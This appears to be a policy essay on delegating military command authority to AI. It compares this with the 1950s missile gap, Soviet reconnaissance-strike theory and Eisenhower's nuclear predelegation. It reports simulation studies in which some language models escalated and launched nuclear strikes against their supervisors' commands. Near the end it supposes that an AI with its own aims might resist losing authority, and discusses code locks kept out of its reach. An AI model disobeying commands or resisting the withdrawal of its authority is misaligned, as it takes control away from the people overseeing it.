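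According to DefenceTalk's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND's researchers also pointed out that deterrence used to depend mainly on people understanding other people, but that people will now also have to predict what the enemy's software will do, and the software will have to interpret what people do. A targeting program might classify a ship that slows down to show restraint as an easier target.

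A single game is weak evidence about how often such escalation would happen, and the researchers recommended playing through more scenarios. The players also knew that nobody would die and that no court or legislature would question them afterward, which could make them quicker than a real commander to raise the autonomy setting. A game is also a poor test of whether delegation can be reversed, because players can turn a setting back without consequence. Designers could add penalties for reversal to the rules, but the result would then depend partly on the penalties they chose.

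In other games, the researchers rather than the players decide which systems are autonomous. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in small battles. Such a game can help estimate how much autonomy helps in a fight, which is one of the quantities in the threshold model, but not whether an officer would permit it.

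In a growing number of simulations, language models take the place of leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands. For *The Prompt War* (2025), Chupilkin asked models to score a proposed invasion from 0 to 100 under different conditions. High domestic support and a high chance of victory each added more than 20 points in his main test, but average scores ranged from 2.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 39.1 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a government's choice of supplier could matter a great deal. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between AI players representing two nuclear-armed countries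 with a border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. These results are a reason to be careful about giving such models authority, but they don't show whether people will do so, because the researchers gave the models that authority when they set up the simulations.

A better test of the ratchet would ask officers for a decision instead of an opinion. Researchers could give officers who have commanded air defenses a draft order that lets their batteries fire without approval until dawn. Half would read that the enemy's batteries still need human approval to fire, and half that they don't. The enemy's missiles would be equally fast in both versions. The researchers would count how many officers in each group signed. They could then tell the second group that the intelligence was wrong and see how many canceled the order.

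## Earlier cases of rivals loosening or tightening command authority

The experience of American leaders in the late 1950s roughly matches that experiment, in which officers act on wrong intelligence about a rival and then learn the truth. They believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they kept building after they learned otherwise. During the same years, President Eisenhower gave a few commanders standing authority to use nuclear weapons, and his successors withdrew some of it. From the 1970s, Soviet, American and Chinese officers drew conclusions from one another's weapons and writings, and this history can be used to test how well rivals read each other's texts.

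### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union led the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). This "missile gap" did not exist. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. In December, American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet missile program had "an extremely high priority" and might be on a crash basis, according to an essay by the CIA (1975). In February 1960, they projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961.

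Analysts estimated the number of Soviet bombers from good information about production and air force units, but for missiles, as the CIA (1961) acknowledged, they relied much more on indirect evidence and "insights drawn from Soviet military thinking". In April 1960 a group of intelligence officers reported that it could find only one operational missile site, the test range at Tyuratam. An American who uses articles in *PLA Daily* to estimate how much China has delegated to machines relies on similar evidence.

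By late 1961, satellite photographs, intercepted communications and spies had largely settled how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had deployed. On September 21, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), available from the State Department, cut the estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later evidence put the number below ten. Analysts now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model. Meanwhile, Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

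The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the number at about 50 and expecting about 250 by mid-1963. One of his four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial force. His service stood to operate most of the American missiles built in response.

The American buildup continued after the error was corrected. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. Seven weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. The first Minuteman missiles went on alert in October 1962, a year after the September estimate, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of them, along with 54 larger ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. That year McNamara said that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had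 known more about Soviet plans.

The gap was only one cause. The Pentagon had started both programs before the alarm peaked, and planners also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack. By mid-1964 the Soviet Union had 205 to 235 ICBM launchers, according to a later estimate also published by the State Department. That was roughly what analysts had predicted for 1961, so an official who had believed in the gap could have concluded that the prediction was wrong only about timing.

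The episode is good evidence that a country can act on a mistaken view of its rival and not reverse the action after learning of the mistake. But the United States was buying weapons, and the lesson applies to command authority only if changes in authority are as hard to reverse as a missile program.

### The reconnaissance-strike complex

A reconnaissance-strike complex is a network that joins sensors, computerized command and long-range precision weapons so that a force can hit a target soon after finding it. The term is Soviet, but American engineers built the parts first. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined several of them in a program called Assault Breaker, meant to destroy Soviet tanks far behind the front.

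Soviet officers considered the program more important than most Americans did. According to Adamski's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, theorists had expected since the mid-1970s that new technology would transform war, and they took the American weapons as confirmation. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, led this work. He and his colleagues thought precision weapons were approaching the effect of tactical nuclear ones. They expected computers to shorten the time between detecting a target and destroying it, and to give headquarters more control.

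Soviet journals attributed the complex to the American military, and a Soviet military dictionary listed it as a "foreign term", while American specialists treated it as a purely Soviet concept with no Western equivalent.

The CIA had translated a major Soviet book on the subject by 1974, and its analysts correctly described the parts of the complex in the early 1980s. Yet American intelligence predicted that none of the new technologies, even in combination, would revolutionize war in the foreseeable future. Adamski finds in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* that most of the defense establishment took nearly a decade to see the significance of what it had read. American readers underestimated the Soviet texts despite accurate translation, whereas American summaries of PLA writing tend to exaggerate its significance.

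Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals, found a use for the Soviet writings sooner. In his 2002 foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), he recalled that the Soviets seemed very concerned about the new American weapons. His office therefore concluded that it would be useful "to intensify those concerns by further investment". This differs from the ratchet because Marshall wanted more of these weapons because they worried the Soviets, not because the Soviets had them. The players in RAND's war game who raised their systems' autonomy to signal resolve reasoned similarly.

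By 1987 Marshall had decided that the Soviet theorists were right. During the Gulf War of 1991 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, to examine the question. In a text for the Office of Net Assessment (1992), since declassified, Krepinevich took the name "military-technical revolution" from the Russians and suggested that the complex they had predicted might have first appeared in the American forces that defeated Iraq. He also warned that Americans had to think the matter through themselves before accepting Russian premises. In 1993 Marshall began calling it a "revolution in military affairs" to stress that new methods and organizations mattered more than technology. The phrase dominated American defense debates for the rest of the decade.

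The Soviets greatly overestimated the American military's progress toward a working complex. Historian Norman Friedman, quoted in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), writes that they believed their rivals were "scientific magicians". They also assumed that both sides would equip themselves at the same rate, so the side with better ideas would win. But the Soviet Union never fully built the complex. Ogarkov quarreled with the defense minister and lost his post in 1984, and the economy could not supply the electronics. Leese (2023) recounts that in 1983 Ogarkov told Leslie Gelb, an American journalist and former official, that the Soviets could not equal American arms "for a generation or two".

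The Americans overestimated how quickly the revolution would arrive. According to Watts (2011), in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, it did not unfold as most observers had expected in the 1990s. Guided weapons rose from 8% of the munitions used in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq to about 65% in 2003. But Marshall, who measured progress against the years between the world wars, still said in 2008 that American forces were "not at 1930". He thought they had mostly become more efficient at traditional fighting, because no enemy had yet fought them with comparable weapons. Other experts disagreed, and one thought American forces had already passed the equivalent of the Second World War.

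In 1993, with the Gulf War in mind, President Jiang Zemin told the PLA to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". In the late 1990s, Chinese writers combined Russian and American ideas about information warfare into an approach that resembled neither, and in 1998 Senior Colonel Wang Baocun told readers of *PLA Daily* that the new military revolution was the chance of a lifetime. The PLA overestimated American precision. Washington blamed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on wrong coordinates, but according to CNAS, Chinese leaders rejected this explanation because they thought American networks could not make such a mistake.

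Americans then read their own ideas into China's response. Robert Work, who had led the Third Offset, co-wrote the CNAS paper, which describes China's military modernization as an "offset strategy" with five lines of effort, including AI. The paper concedes that Chinese strategists do not explicitly describe their aims this way. Similarly, the Soviet Union never completed the planned automated network that Work had cited in his 2015 speeches.

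### Nuclear predelegation

Predelegation is a president's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him first. Eisenhower gave this standing authority to people, not machines. In the mid-1950s he approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. On May 22, 1957, he signed a broader authorization for cases when there was no time or no way to reach him. Detailed instructions followed in late 1959.

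According to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the instructions allowed commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched by a submarine, or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The permission lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor. But the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a tank invasion.

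Eisenhower knew that delegating this authority was dangerous. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he repeatedly tightened the wording to prevent use through accident or misinformation. He also sent the deputy defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to make sure the authorized commanders understood the instructions in the same way. He delegated because an attack could come quickly and contact could be lost. None of the released papers that Burr describes mentions Soviet commanders having similar permission. The missile gap cannot explain the 1957 authorization either, because Eisenhower signed it before the first Soviet ICBM test.

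Later presidents reversed part of this.

| Date | Step | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| June 1962 | Kennedy orders coded locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO | Commanders' emergency instructions, and unlocked weapons elsewhere |
| October 1968 | Johnson ends plans for an automatic full nuclear response if he is dead or missing, and rules out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack in that case | Permission to respond to a nuclear attack |
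| September 1991 | George H. W. Bush withdraws ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and tactical ones from surface ships | Strategic forces |

The locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. A commander whose instructions allowed him to use a weapon therefore still needed the code. A president could give him both the permission and the code in advance.

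Political control was a strong motive for the reversal. Days after Kennedy took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy also wanted to be able to fight a conventional war in Europe first, and a general acting on Eisenhower's instructions could have taken away that choice.

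In 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that allied governments would learn of the instructions and restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil, or even expel American forces. Members of Congress worried about the allies themselves after visiting European bases in 1960 where only a light American guard protected bombs loaded on allied aircraft. With a lock on the weapons, the United States could leave them in Europe and still control them.

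Accidents are a weaker explanation. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Such events made officials more anxious about nuclear weapons in general. But a falling bomb's safety depends on other devices, and a code that stops a disobedient officer adds little to it.

Better communications may have mattered most, because they removed the original reason for delegating. From February 1961 the Air Force kept a command post in the air continuously, and the Pentagon built new command centers over the following years. Eisenhower's permission applied only when the president could not be reached, so each improvement in communications reduced the situations it covered, though no one rewrote the instructions.

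Presidents Kennedy and George H. W. Bush took authority back without waiting for Soviet restraint. Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons between the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Eight days after Bush announced the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts. Rivals have rarely stepped back together in this way, and in this case the Soviet Union was collapsing and both governments feared losing control of its warheads.

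The reversal was also slow and incomplete. Missile submarines went without comparable locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command had set its missiles' codes to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements of predelegation still existed. The decades it took to tighten authority are evidence for a ratchet, although the tightening did eventually happen.

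### Commanders and software compared

The Soviet Union probably did not know about Eisenhower's grant of authority. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Historians did not mention them in print until the early 1980s. Because the instructions were secret, they could not prompt a rival to loosen its own command authority in response, but they could not deter anyone either.

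An order that lets software fire is as easy to hide as Eisenhower's instructions allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons, and a software setting is even easier to hide. But no commander ever used that nuclear authority, whereas armies use drones every day and their enemies collect the wreckage. A rival is therefore more likely to notice that a machine has been given authority than to learn exactly how much. Analysts in 1960 had similarly incomplete information when they exaggerated the Soviet missile force.

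It was also easier to trust the people who held the authority in the 1950s. Eisenhower was confident that his commanders would not exceed their instructions, because he knew them, he could dismiss any of them, and each had decades of service. The software in the imaginary coastal battery is in one way easier to restrict than a general, who could lobby Congress against the change, because its authority can be reduced by changing a setting. But taking that authority back could still be difficult, because the army may no longer have enough trained officers to approve the shots.

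A more general AI system with aims of its own might resist losing authority that served those aims, even if it had behaved well in tests. A certificate of the kind Eisenhower demanded would offer little assurance, because the system has no career to lose and no record of service under pressure. Kennedy's locks are a better precedent, since they did not depend on the holder's willingness to give up the weapon. To copy them, an army would have to build weapons that would not fire without a code and keep that code where the AI could not obtain it.

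A drone that must receive a code during its flight becomes useless if jamming cuts off contact. An army could instead enter the code before launch and make it expire at a set hour. The drone could then finish its attack alone, but it would need a person's permission for the next one.
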